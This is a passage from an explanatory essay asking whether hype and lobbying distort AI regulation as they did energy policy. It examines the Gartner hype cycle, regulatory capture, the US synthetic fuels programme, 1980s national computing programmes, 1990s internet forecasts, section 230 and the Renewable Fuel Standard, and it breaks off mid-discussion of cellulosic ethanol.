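# Does hype distort AI safety regulation and industrial policy as it did in energy?

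## Hype, interest groups and lagging rules: how each can bend a policy

Governments shape new technologies mainly through industrial policy and regulation. Industrial policy supports a chosen industry with subsidies, loans, tax breaks, exemptions or mandates (legal duties to buy, blend or use a set quantity of a product). Regulation limits what the makers of a technology may do, usually to protect safety, health or fair competition. Officials base both partly on forecasts, because the technology is unfinished when they write the law. Since the 1970s, American governments have relied on such forecasts to support synthetic fuel, ethanol, hydrogen and solar power with public money and mandates, and several of the forecasts proved badly wrong. Since 2022, governments have faced similar decisions about artificial intelligence (AI): how much to spend on it, which rules to relax for it, and what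 to require of the companies that build the most capable systems.

A policy is distorted when hype, or pressure from people who stand to gain, makes it differ from what the evidence available at the time would have supported. The outcome alone does not show whether this happened, since an official can back the best bet available and lose, and a distorted policy may turn out well. Regulatory lag is a separate problem, in which a rule is sound when it passes but goes wrong later because the technology changes, even if no one is at fault.

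### Hype, and whether it runs in cycles

Hype is public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them, whether or not they later come true. A company that promises a product for next year without evidence that it can deliver is hyping, even if the product arrives on time.

Many people in business know the idea through the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner publishes for its clients. In 1995 Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn noticed that press interest in new technologies tended to rise, fall and then, after a year or two, rise again, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. The curve has five phases. An "innovation trigger", often with no usable product behind it, brings publicity, which grows to a "peak of inflated expectations". Trials then disappoint, weaker producers fail, and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment".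 Better products lead up a "slope of enlightenment" to the "plateau of productivity", when the technology reaches mainstream adoption.

The evidence that technologies reliably follow Gartner's hype cycle is poor, so officials have little basis for using it to decide when to discount expectations or when to lend. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed Gartner's energy and utility reports for 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They checked three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and search requests, and concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the method, which had no mathematical model underneath. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with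 its reports. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily in the form of Gartner's cycle.

Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the annual Hype Cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became ubiquitous, "emergent computing" vanished, and speech recognition, which looked almost ready, took decades longer to mature. David Gerard, a writer critical of cryptocurrency, quotes Mullany's conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Mullany thought the curve appealed to people because they remember the technologies that recovered and forget the ones that did not. Gerard adds that some entries disappear from one year's chart to the next, and that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without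 ever having been at the peak.

However, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most of them pass through all five stages. The abstract of that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), describes a set of indices for ranking the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 and reports no such result. Officials therefore have to look at the technology itself, rather than expect a recovery because enthusiasm has slumped or a crash because it has peaked.

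Hype itself is easier to document than the cycle, and the best record of it around public policy comes from cars. In *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016) tracked American expectations of alternative fuels from 1980 to 2013. They define hype more neutrally, as a period of rising attention and expectations. They searched the New York Times, screened out short and irrelevant pieces, and kept 963 articles. Five coders marked each statement about a benefit or a drawback, and the researchers measured expectations as the number of positive statements minus the number of negative ones. They compared this measure with the number of prototypes shown by the 15 largest carmakers and with research spending by the US Department of Energy. Agreement among the coders, corrected for chance, was only fair to moderate, so the fine detail of the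 curves deserves little trust, but the broad waves are clear.

Attention moved from methanol and natural gas in the late 1980s to electric cars in the early 1990s, then to hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels, and then back to electric cars. Hydrogen shows how attention rose and fell. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors each announced that they would be selling hydrogen vehicles by 2004. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.3 billion for research and said that the first car driven by a child born that day might run on hydrogen. Department of Energy funding rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007. In 2009 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, told Congress that a mass market was unlikely within 20 years. By 2013 funding had fallen to less than a third of its 2007 level, and practically no hydrogen cars had reached the market.

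Presidents set targets in other waves too: half a million methanol vehicles by 1996, competitive ethanol from woody plants by 2012, and a million electric cars by 2015. The country missed all three. Melton and colleagues criticize governments for announcing such goals without a plan to reach them and with little thought for supply or what buyers would accept.

The study does not conclude that hype does more harm than good. Shared optimism can justify investment and bring firms to work towards the same end, which matters most for technologies that need new infrastructure, such as refuelling stations. Excessive optimism sets targets nobody can meet, and the disappointment drives away funders, including those who might have supported the work to completion. The study also cannot separate cause from effect, because promises attract public money, which in turn prompts more promises. With hydrogen,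 the rush of prototypes came before the peak in press coverage. The study's data end in 2013, when the second wave of electric cars was still under way. Electric cars made up 0.7% of new car sales in the United States in 2014 and about a fifth of new car sales worldwide ten years later.

Some promises are much harder to check than a car due in 2004. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for claims of civilisational change set so far in the future that nobody can test them now. Such claims keep attracting money and attention because they have no deadline to miss. The paper applies the term to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. It is a theoretical attack on the AI industry and treats AGI as technically unproven, a premise that looks weaker after the progress of 2026. The point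 about deadlines holds even if that premise is wrong. If a law rests on a claim about the distant future rather than next year, it may outlast everyone who voted for it before the claim can be tested.

### Capture

Interest groups can bend a policy without any hype. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account starts from powers that governments have and companies lack, such as barring newcomers from a market, holding up prices and hampering rival products. These favours are worth a great deal to a few firms and cost each customer very little. If a licensing rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms, each firm gains $20 million and each customer loses $2. The firms will hire lobbyists to win that money, but few customers will write to a legislator about $2. Legislators who need votes and campaign money therefore hear mainly from the firms, and the rule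 passes and stays. On this view, an industry may well seek regulation.

Later scholars widened the idea of regulatory capture because an industry may also want a weak rule, an exemption, lax enforcement or no rule. The term now covers industry influence that turns a rule or a regulator towards private interests and against the public interest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and does so because industry influenced the people who made it. That influence can come through lobbying, donations, the prospect of a job in the industry, control over what officials know, and a shared background that makes the industry's view feel like common sense. Firms can also work through academics, think tanks and the press.

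Influence alone is therefore not capture. Companies know things about their products that officials do not, and regulators who refused to listen would write worse rules. It is not capture when firms lobby for a rule that serves the public, or when officials mistakenly devise a bad rule on their own.

The hard part of the test is deciding what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 separate goals, from preventing harm (which came up in 15 of the interviews) to innovation and legal certainty. Whether someone sees capture in a strict rule or a loose one depends on whether they put innovation or safety first. Companies also allege capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some of them are sincere, since the charge is a convenient way to oppose a safety rule. In early 2024, most of their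 interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the cost of complying

Firms seldom admit that a policy they want is a favour to them. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how they benefit when others give a moral case for the same policy, using the example of laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists argue for the ban in public on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. They can stay silent and help the politicians who vote for the ban, and those politicians can justify their vote by pointing to the Baptists.

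This story is a good reason to look closely at a rule's details. The Baptists and the bootleggers can agree that there should be a rule but want different things from it, and the profit depends on the details. A company's support for a rule doesn't discredit it, since the Baptists may be right about drink however much the bootleggers earn.

It often matters whether the cost of complying with a rule grows with the size of the firm. Suppose a software subscription earns its seller $15 per customer a year. One large firm has 10 million customers and five small firms have 100,000 each. A new rule requires every seller to spend $2 million a year on testing and paperwork. That costs the large firm 20 cents per customer. It costs each small firm $20 per customer, which is more than it earns, so each one loses half a million dollars a year and closes. If their 500,000 customers all move to the large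 firm, it gains $7.5 million a year and pays $2 million to comply. The large firm can truthfully call the rule a burden, but it ends up $5.5 million a year better off.

Lawmakers can reverse this by exempting small sellers, which gives the large firm a strong reason to fight the rule. The testing may be worth having even if it means losing five small firms. The arithmetic shows that an official can learn little from a firm's support for a rule, or its complaints about the cost, until she knows who has to comply and what it costs each of them.

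### Acting early or acting late

Unlike the firms Stigler described, a new industry does not yet have lobbyists, and Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, builds an argument on that difference in *Regulating AI* (2025). He argues that people learn what a technology does to society mostly by using it, since laboratory tests go only so far, and so officials learn faster when the industry grows faster. As the industry grows, it also gains political strength, which comes from the votes of the people who work in and around it, the public's sympathy, money, and how well its supporters are spread across electoral districts. By the time officials know which rule is right, the industry may be strong enough to block it. His warning example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

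Early firms can also gain an advantage over later ones by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. A newcomer with a different and perhaps better design then has reason to copy them, and the alternatives go unexplored. Callander proposes giving a named agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, and keeping the firms that have the money separate from those that provide jobs and are popular with the public. He concedes that industry may capture the agency.

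The chapter's argument is theoretical, with no data on how fast industries gain strength or how often they win. Firms in the same industry also disagree, and Callander hopes that AI firms will, because rivals who lobby against each other give officials more information.

Callander's race is a political version of an older problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, changing its course is easy, but nobody can foresee the harms well enough to know which change to make. By the time the harms are clear, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. An industry can be protected from change both by this entanglement and by the lobbying Callander describes.

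The dilemma puts two pieces of sensible advice in conflict. People worried about hype will tell officials to wait for evidence, while people persuaded by Callander will tell them to act before the industry does, when claims are least tested and those who know most about the technology are selling it. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. A law can allow for this with an expiry date, a scheduled review or a waiver that lets officials lower a target nobody can meet. The United States needed such a waiver for its mandate on fuel from woody plants and farm waste, because the fuel scarcely existed when the quotas fell due.

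Rules lag behind technology when a law has no such device, or has one that nobody uses. A fixed quota, size limit or deadline reflects what its drafters expected, and the technology may fall short of that or overshoot it. Interest groups that profit from an outdated rule will then defend it, so a rule that began as an honest mistake can survive because of their pressure.

Because these faults look alike from a distance, four questions help to tell them apart in any one case:

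1. *Who claimed what about the technology?* The answer should include what evidence they had at the time, and whether they stood to profit.
2. *What did the policy fix in law or money?* A speech costs little to take back. A quota in a statute or a signed loan costs a great deal.
3. *Who gained?* This takes in firms that gained by seeing a rule weakened or dropped, as well as those that a rule protected or paid.
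4. *What happened, and how quickly could officials correct the policy?* A wrong forecast that they can undo within a year may cost less than a nearly right one that binds them for fifteen.

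## Three technology booms before 2005: synthetic fuel, national AI programmes and the internet

### Synthetic fuel, 1979 to 1986

On 30 June 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance private plants. Synthetic fuel is oil or gas that comes from something other than an ordinary well, chiefly coal, tar sands and oil shale, a rock that gives off oil when heated. The industry barely existed, but Congress gave the corporation targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and a budget that could reach $88 billion. Less than six years later Congress abolished it, with production still far below the first target.

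Synthetic fuel cost more to make than oil cost to buy, so the plan made commercial sense only if oil became much more expensive. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Energy Plan II* (1979), published two months before Carter announced his plan, had three scenarios, in which oil reached $17, $23 and $30 a barrel in 1990 (in 1979 dollars). The forecasters assumed that substitutes such as shale oil and coal liquids would cost $27, $32 and $38 in the same scenarios, so producers would still have lost $8 to $10 a barrel.

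The department admitted in a printed note that those figures were already out of date when published, because the analysts had finished most of the work before the Iranian revolution pushed prices up. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the average official price of oil from OPEC, the exporters' cartel, rose from about $12 a barrel in 1978 to $30.87 in 1980 and $34.50 in 1981. Many forecasters then predicted that prices would keep rising. According to Time, some experts in 1980 expected $60 by the end of the decade.

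Expectations of high oil prices lasted even after prices began to fall. In *The Value of Oil Price Projections*, Nakicenovic and Schrattenholzer (1985) collected 61 forecasts from a 1983 poll. The median forecast for 2000 was 48% above the 1980 price, and the lowest was 38% below it. The real price in 2000 was about 60% below the 1980 price. The forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Of 15 published studies that the two researchers examined, eight presented the price as an assumption or an expert's opinion, and another took it from someone else.

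High prices made the plan look sensible, but its numbers came from congressional staff. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013) traces them through archives and about 90 interviews, which also covered two other fuel programmes. Early in 1979, two staff members who had been impressed by a visit to coal-to-oil plants in South Africa drafted a $2 billion scheme. One of them worked out that the armed forces used about 500,000 barrels of fuel a day, and that became the target, although military consumption has no bearing on how many plants anyone could build.

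Political pressure to look decisive then grew. Drivers were queuing for fuel, and Carter's approval rating fell to 25% in July. The House majority leader, Jim Wright, raised the scheme to $3 billion and 2 million barrels a day, and the House passed it by 368 votes to 25. A Senate committee took up a $5 billion bill. On 15 July Carter proposed $88 billion in a televised speech. The figure in a White House draft two weeks earlier was $40 billion, and officials later told Breetz that the larger one came from a forecast of what a new tax on oil companies would raise. Most of the technical and economic analysis was done after the speech.

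Congress had been warned about synthetic fuels. Its own research service estimated that even large subsidies would yield no more than 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day by 1990. Joskow and Pindyck's *Synthetic Fuels* questioned in 1979 whether the government should subsidise these fuels at all. The energy economist Hans Landsberg later wrote in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* that one plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year and employ perhaps 4,000 people. Nobody had ever built such a plant, and the 1987 target called for ten. The targets were a distortion because they went beyond what the evidence then supported, though a smaller programme to learn what the fuels cost might not have been.

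The record fits Stigler's model badly, since the model predicts an industry that wanted the money. Environmental groups fought the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The American Petroleum Institute opposed it, partly because a tax on oil companies was to pay for it, and the coal industry distrusted a clause that allowed government-owned plants. All three backed a rival Senate bill worth $3.9 billion, which lost by 57 votes to 37. Supporters of the larger version then won by 65 to 19, after adding $13 billion for ethanol, solar power and other causes favoured by senators who cared little about synthetic fuel.

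But the industries were partly responsible too. Exxon and other oil companies told Congress that the country urgently needed a large synthetic fuel industry, though they objected to the means, and some smaller oil companies were keen on loan guarantees. Breetz argues that such endorsements made the targets look respectable.

The corporation asked for proposals and received 204, but ended up with only two working plants of its own, according to Marlay and Koske's *Technology Policy for Energy and Climate Change* (2005). Both plants, Cool Water in California and a Dow Chemical plant in Louisiana, turned coal into gas for generating electricity. Two larger ventures predated the corporation. Resources' *Synfuels* (1983) gives their planned output as the equivalent of 22,000 barrels a day for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which made gas from coal, and 10,000 for Union Oil's shale plant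 in Colorado. Their combined planned output was about 6% of the 1987 target.

The cost to taxpayers depended on the kind of support. Under a price guarantee, the government pays the difference when the market price falls below an agreed figure, so it owes nothing until a plant produces. Cool Water had a price guarantee of up to $120 million. Union Oil had one worth $400 million, but technical faults kept its plant from working properly and most of the money went unspent for years. A loan guarantee is riskier for the government, which must pay if the owners default. Great Plains had one for $1.5 billion. The plant worked, but its gas cost more to make than it could sell for, and in 1985 the sponsors defaulted, leaving the Department of Energy with the plant. The department sold it to an electricity cooperative in 1988 for $85 million and a share of future income.

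As early as February 1982, the corporation's board concluded that the targets would be hard to meet and began to favour a variety of technologies over volume. That May, Exxon abandoned a huge shale project in Colorado, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1983), a briefing for Congress, judged that 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. In 1984 the corporation's president resigned over an alleged conflict of interest, which left the board too small to approve anything. Congress then cut the corporation's funds and dropped the targets.

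Even so, the board approved another $500 million in guarantees for Union Oil in October 1985. Two months later Congress voted to abolish the corporation, effective April 1986, according to its audit office, the GAO.

A Senate clause had limited the damage by releasing only about $20 billion at the start and requiring Congress to approve a strategy before the corporation could commit the other $68 billion. The corporation never committed that money. President Ronald Reagan's administration did not intend to ask for more, and *Synthetic Fail* (Bennett, 2021) describes the corporation as an easy target for Reagan's budget cutters.

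### Why failing projects survive

The federal synthetic fuel programme ended unusually quickly. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen and Noll, 1991) compares it with five other federal attempts to develop commercial technology, including the supersonic airliner, the space shuttle and an experimental nuclear reactor. Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the communications satellite had repaid its cost, though she also praised the solar-cell programme.

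In their explanation, members of Congress support a new technology for its broad appeal, when nobody's district depends on it yet. Pressure to show results then pushes agencies into building a large demonstration plant before the research is ready. Once the contracts are signed, particular companies and towns have jobs to lose. Their representatives will trade votes to save those jobs, while the taxpayers who would benefit from cancellation hardly notice. Problems with cost or performance therefore emerge just as the project becomes hardest to stop.

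In 1971 officials estimated that the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee would cost about $400 million, and ten years later the estimate was above $3 billion. President Carter tried to cancel the reactor in 1977, but Congress kept funding it until 1983. Howard Baker, a Tennessee senator who led the Senate's Republicans, was one of its chief defenders.

There were signs of the same thing in coal. In 1978 the Department of Energy wanted two demonstration plants for a process that dissolves coal in a solvent, one to make solid fuel and one to make liquid. White House budget staff objected that the two technologies overlapped by 80%. The sites were in Kentucky and in West Virginia, the home state of the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd. But most of the corporation's plants never hired anyone, so when oil prices fell and the companies withdrew, few towns had jobs to defend. Cohen and Noll's theory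 explains why projects persist better than it explains why the corporation was created, since the corporation came out of a contest between politicians whom the main industries were trying to restrain.

### The race with Japan, 1981 to 1994

Fear of a foreign rival can drive a technology boom, as an oil shock can. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign scientists to Tokyo to hear about its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would reason from stored knowledge, using programs written as statements of logic and many processors working at once. The planners aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences (single steps of reasoning) per second, when a good machine of the day managed about 100,000. They also hoped the machines would translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. In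 1982 the ministry opened an institute, ICOT, for the ten-year project, and eight Japanese electronics companies lent it researchers.

Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips, so the plan attracted wide attention abroad. The loudest warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), they wrote that Japan might come to dominate the computer industry and called for an American national centre in response. Feigenbaum was an expert in the field and had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with a long list of rules. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked the book that year in the *New York Review of Books* for its inflated claims about what such machines could do.

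In the United States the money came through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. In October 1983 it published a plan called Strategic Computing, which asked for $600 million over five years. The plan promised three military systems: a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a program to help admirals manage a battle. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes two motives behind the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to strengthen the whole field, for reasons that predated the alarm about Japan. His director, Robert Cooper, needed a case that would persuade Congress, and the military demonstrations and the Japanese threat both gave him one.

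American computer companies also took advantage of the fear. Several set up a joint research company in Texas, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced the penalties firms could face under competition law for doing research together. The law stayed in force after the fear that helped produce it had faded, and it may have been good policy anyway.

Britain's programme was the most direct response to the 1981 Tokyo conference. A British delegation attended, and the government then asked John Alvey of British Telecom to lead a committee on what to do. The Alvey programme began in 1983 with £350 million over five years, £200 million from the state and £150 million from industry. Companies and universities worked together on chips, software engineering, human-machine interfaces and what the programme called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". This name avoided the term "artificial intelligence",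 which had been out of favour in Britain since a damning official review in 1973. A few large firms, including GEC, Plessey and the computer maker ICL, took part in a large share of the projects.

Japan's programme did roughly what its engineers set out to do, but it had very little effect. ICOT built several parallel machines and reached the lower end of its target speed range. But ordinary commercial processors improved so quickly that customers had no reason to buy special hardware, and few programmers wanted to work in ICOT's logic languages. The programme did not produce machines that could talk and translate. When the main phase ended in 1992, MITI offered the software for free, and the *New York Times* reported a cost of more than $400 million. By the end of an extension in 1994, the total was about 57 billion yen. Machine translation became good about 25 years after the deadline,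 through methods that learned from huge collections of text rather than from rules of logic.

DARPA spent about $1 billion in ten years. Its driverless vehicle drove slowly along a test road near Denver in 1985 and reached about 20 kilometres an hour by 1987, but it was still far from able to scout a battlefield. DARPA ended the project soon afterwards. The pilot's assistant never went into service, although the Navy used a planning program at its Pacific Fleet headquarters. New managers had already cut much of the AI work in 1987 because they were convinced that expert systems were a dead end. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed to produce machine intelligence but advanced parallel computing and other fields.

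The official evaluation of Alvey, published in 1991, found that the programme had taught British companies and universities to work together but had not halted the industry's decline. The Japanese company Fujitsu, one of ICOT's eight partners, had bought 80% of ICL in 1990.

The three governments were wrong about the danger and, to varying degrees, about the technology, but they suffered little for it because they were funding research year by year, with no quotas to meet or plants to rescue. Failed projects left behind trained people and some useful tools, and DARPA could cut a project within a budget cycle. It is impossible to test whether governments would have spent the money without the fear of Japan. Britain almost certainly would not have spent it in that form, while in the United States the fear seems mainly to have increased funding that DARPA already wanted.

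### The traffic that doubled every 100 days

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, private investors took most of the risk and officials mainly encouraged them. Much of that encouragement relied on one statistic. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published by the US Department of Commerce in April 1998, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The figure came from a white paper by Inktomi, a company that sold software for handling web traffic. It was also often cited by executives at UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks and belonged to the telephone company WorldCom, and who had a financial interest in selling network capacity and supporting the share price.

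Doubling every 100 days means growing about twelve and a half times in a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, thought this implausible and set out to check. For *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), he and his colleague Kerry Coffman added up traffic from the networks that published figures, and estimated the rest from the capacity of the other networks' lines and how full those lines were. They kept updating their estimates, and found that traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, then roughly doubled each year.

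The two growth rates quickly produce very different traffic figures. The right-hand column below starts from 3,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, which is within Coffman and Odlyzko's range, and doubles every 100 days.

| End of year | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | about 38,000 |
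| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | about 470,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | about 5.9 million |

By the end of 2000 the popular figure was too high by a factor of roughly 200. The estimates have wide margins because the largest networks kept their traffic secret, but no plausible error could explain a gap that large. People treated a statement that was true of one year as if it always held, and kept repeating it after the evidence against it was published.

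Telephone and network companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use, and many went bankrupt after 2000. WorldCom's failure in July 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time, although its immediate cause was a huge accounting fraud. The traffic figure circulated among investors and in official speeches, but there is much less evidence that it affected federal policy. The two main statements of American internet policy date from 1996 and 1997, before the Department of Commerce published the figure, so it cannot have been the reason for them. At most it made officials more comfortable with a choice they had already made.

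### The computers that would need half the grid

A second forecast had a clearer sponsor. In May 1999 Peter Huber, a lawyer and writer, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant, published "Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming" in *Forbes*. They calculated that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and all computers and chips about 13%. They thought half the grid might be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills had done the underlying study for the Greening Earth Society, a group founded by a coal-buying association of electricity companies. From 2000 he and Huber also sold an investment newsletter about companies in the power business.

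That December, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre in California, checked the calculation behind the 8%. Mills had multiplied the number of machines by the power each one drew and the hours it ran, and they found that he had overstated many of these inputs. For example, he assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, when the actual figure was nearer 150. A computer that runs for 12 hours a week would use 624 kilowatt-hours a year at 1,000 watts, but 94 at 150 watts. Such corrections reduced Mills's estimate for the internet from 8% to around 1%.

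A full count by the same laboratory in 2001 found that office and network equipment used about 2% of American electricity, or 3% with telephone networks and the manufacture of electronics included. A separate study for the Department of Energy reached a similar figure in 2002. As for the forecast, total electricity sales in the United States grew by less than a tenth in two decades, from about 3.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2000 to about 3.7 trillion in 2020. Data centres still used only about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, though forecasters now expect that share to rise with AI.

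The claim did reach politicians. Mills testified at a House subcommittee hearing on the internet's energy use in February 2000, and George W. Bush repeated the 8% figure during his presidential campaign that year. In May 2001 his administration published a national energy plan that called for 1,300 to 1,900 new power plants by 2020. That number came from the government's standard projection that electricity demand would grow by about 1.8% a year. The official forecasters had not adopted Huber and Mills's figures. Their own projection was too high mainly because they expected the growth of earlier decades to continue.

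In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy analyst Lovins (2025) goes further. He writes that top officials believed the coal industry's claim, which he dates to 2020 rather than the following decade, and that this led to hundreds of unneeded power plants that lost investors money. Lovins is a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, and his claim that this belief led to the unneeded plants is an allegation. American companies did add well over 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in the decade after 2000, and several of the builders went bankrupt or came close to it when the market turned out to be full.

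Other causes explain most of the boom in power plant construction, however. Congress and federal regulators had opened wholesale electricity markets to independent companies during the 1990s, gas was cheap, a new kind of gas turbine was very efficient, and electricity prices jumped in several regions between 1998 and 2001. Developers were ordering turbines before Huber and Mills's article came out, and they built gas plants, although Huber and Mills had argued for coal. Some lenders may well have found the story about computers reassuring, but nobody has shown that a particular plant, loan or law depended on it.

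### What the internet rules left out

By 1997 American officials had decided to regulate the internet lightly, and this time the policy rested on better evidence than the statistics quoted about the internet. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive posts and so acted like a publisher. The ruling made it legally safer to leave everything up than to moderate. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a clause to remove that incentive, and it became section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. Online services would not count as the publisher of what their users posted, and they could take material down in good faith without becoming liable for the rest.

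The legal protection for online companies was part of a bargain, in which the same law made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of the criminal ban as a breach of free speech, but the protection for companies remained. In November a federal appeals court interpreted that protection broadly. Someone had posted fake advertisements on the online service AOL for T-shirts that made light of the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and he received a flood of threats. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. The court ruled that he could not sue the company even if it had known about the posts and been slow to remove them. Victims could still sue the author, who in this case was anonymous, but Congress had provided no procedure for getting a post removed.

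Privacy was the other large gap. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. Companies would write their own privacy rules, and the government would reconsider if that failed. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85% collected personal information, while only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it. Congress passed a law that year to protect the online privacy of children under 13. In May 2000 the commission asked Congress for a general federal privacy law, after finding that only a fifth of sites met its four basic standards of notice, choice, access and security. Congress had still not passed one 25 years later.

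The origin of these rules can be explained without hype or capture. Online services did want section 230, but it answered a real problem, and the companies that later profited most from it, such as Google (founded in 1998) and Facebook (2004), did not yet exist to lobby for it. The fault was regulatory lag. Lawmakers were thinking of bulletin boards and small shops, and they gave section 230 neither an expiry date nor a scheduled review. They did not narrow it substantially until 2018, when they removed the protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. By then some of the largest companies in the world depended on it and had ample money to defend it.

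## Biofuel mandates, 2005 to 2026

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires American fuel suppliers to use a set quantity of fuel made from plants and waste each year. Unlike section 230, it had an escape clause in case its drafters' expectations proved wrong. Officials needed the clause from the first year of the new targets, because Congress had based the most ambitious part of the programme on a fuel that nobody was yet making commercially. That part failed, at little direct cost to drivers. The programme's larger effects have come from corn ethanol, which was already a proven product.

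### How the mandate works

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006 and 7.5 billion by 2012. In December 2007 the Energy Independence and Security Act set a much steeper schedule, from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022. The Senate passed the act by 86 votes to 8 and the House by 314 to 100. Congress left the volumes after 2022 to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency must weigh six factors, including the environment, energy security, fuel costs and the rural economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2023), a briefing for Congress.

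The fuel categories are nested. Part of the total renewable fuel quota must be advanced biofuel, which has to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 50% compared with gasoline or diesel, counted from the field to the exhaust pipe. Part of the advanced quota must be cellulosic fuel, which is made from stalks, grass, wood and similar material and has to cut emissions by at least 60%. Another part must be diesel made from vegetable oil or animal fat. Corn ethanol has no quota of its own and fills the gap between the advanced quota and the total. For 2022 the law set a total of 36 billion gallons, including 21 billion of advanced biofuel, of which 16 billion had to be cellulosic. That left 15 billion for corn ethanol.

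The EPA enforces the quotas with credits called Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs. It sets each percentage standard by dividing the national quota by the gasoline and diesel it expects the country to use. If the quota is 18 billion gallons and expected sales are 180 billion, the standard is 10%, and a refiner that sells 1 billion gallons owes 100 million RINs. A biofuel producer creates one RIN per gallon of ethanol, and more per gallon of fuels that contain more energy, such as renewable diesel. Once someone blends the fuel into the supply, the RIN can be traded separately. Refiners hand in RINs they have collected or bought, or carry a shortfall into the next year. Cellulosic RINs are especially useful because they count towards the cellulosic, advanced and total quotas at once.

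Congress knew that cellulosic fuel might arrive late. Each November the EPA has to project the next year's output, and if the projection is below the figure in the law, it must lower the quota to match. It must then also sell waiver credits, which a refiner can hand in instead of cellulosic RINs. The law sets their price at $3.00 minus the average wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline, with a floor of 25 cents, adjusted for inflation. Credits therefore get cheaper as gasoline gets more expensive, and their price fell from $1.56 in 2010 to 42 cents in 2013. A general waiver also lets the EPA lower any quota that would severely harm the economy or the environment, or for which supply is inadequate.

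### What Congress heard about cellulosic fuel

Yeast can make ethanol from corn because enzymes easily turn the starch in the kernel into sugar. Cellulose, which stiffens the walls of plant cells, is much harder to break down. A factory has to weaken it with heat or chemicals, split it into sugars with acid or enzymes, and then ferment the sugars. Cellulosic ethanol was attractive because the stalks and grass it is made from are not food, and because it was expected to cut emissions more than corn ethanol.

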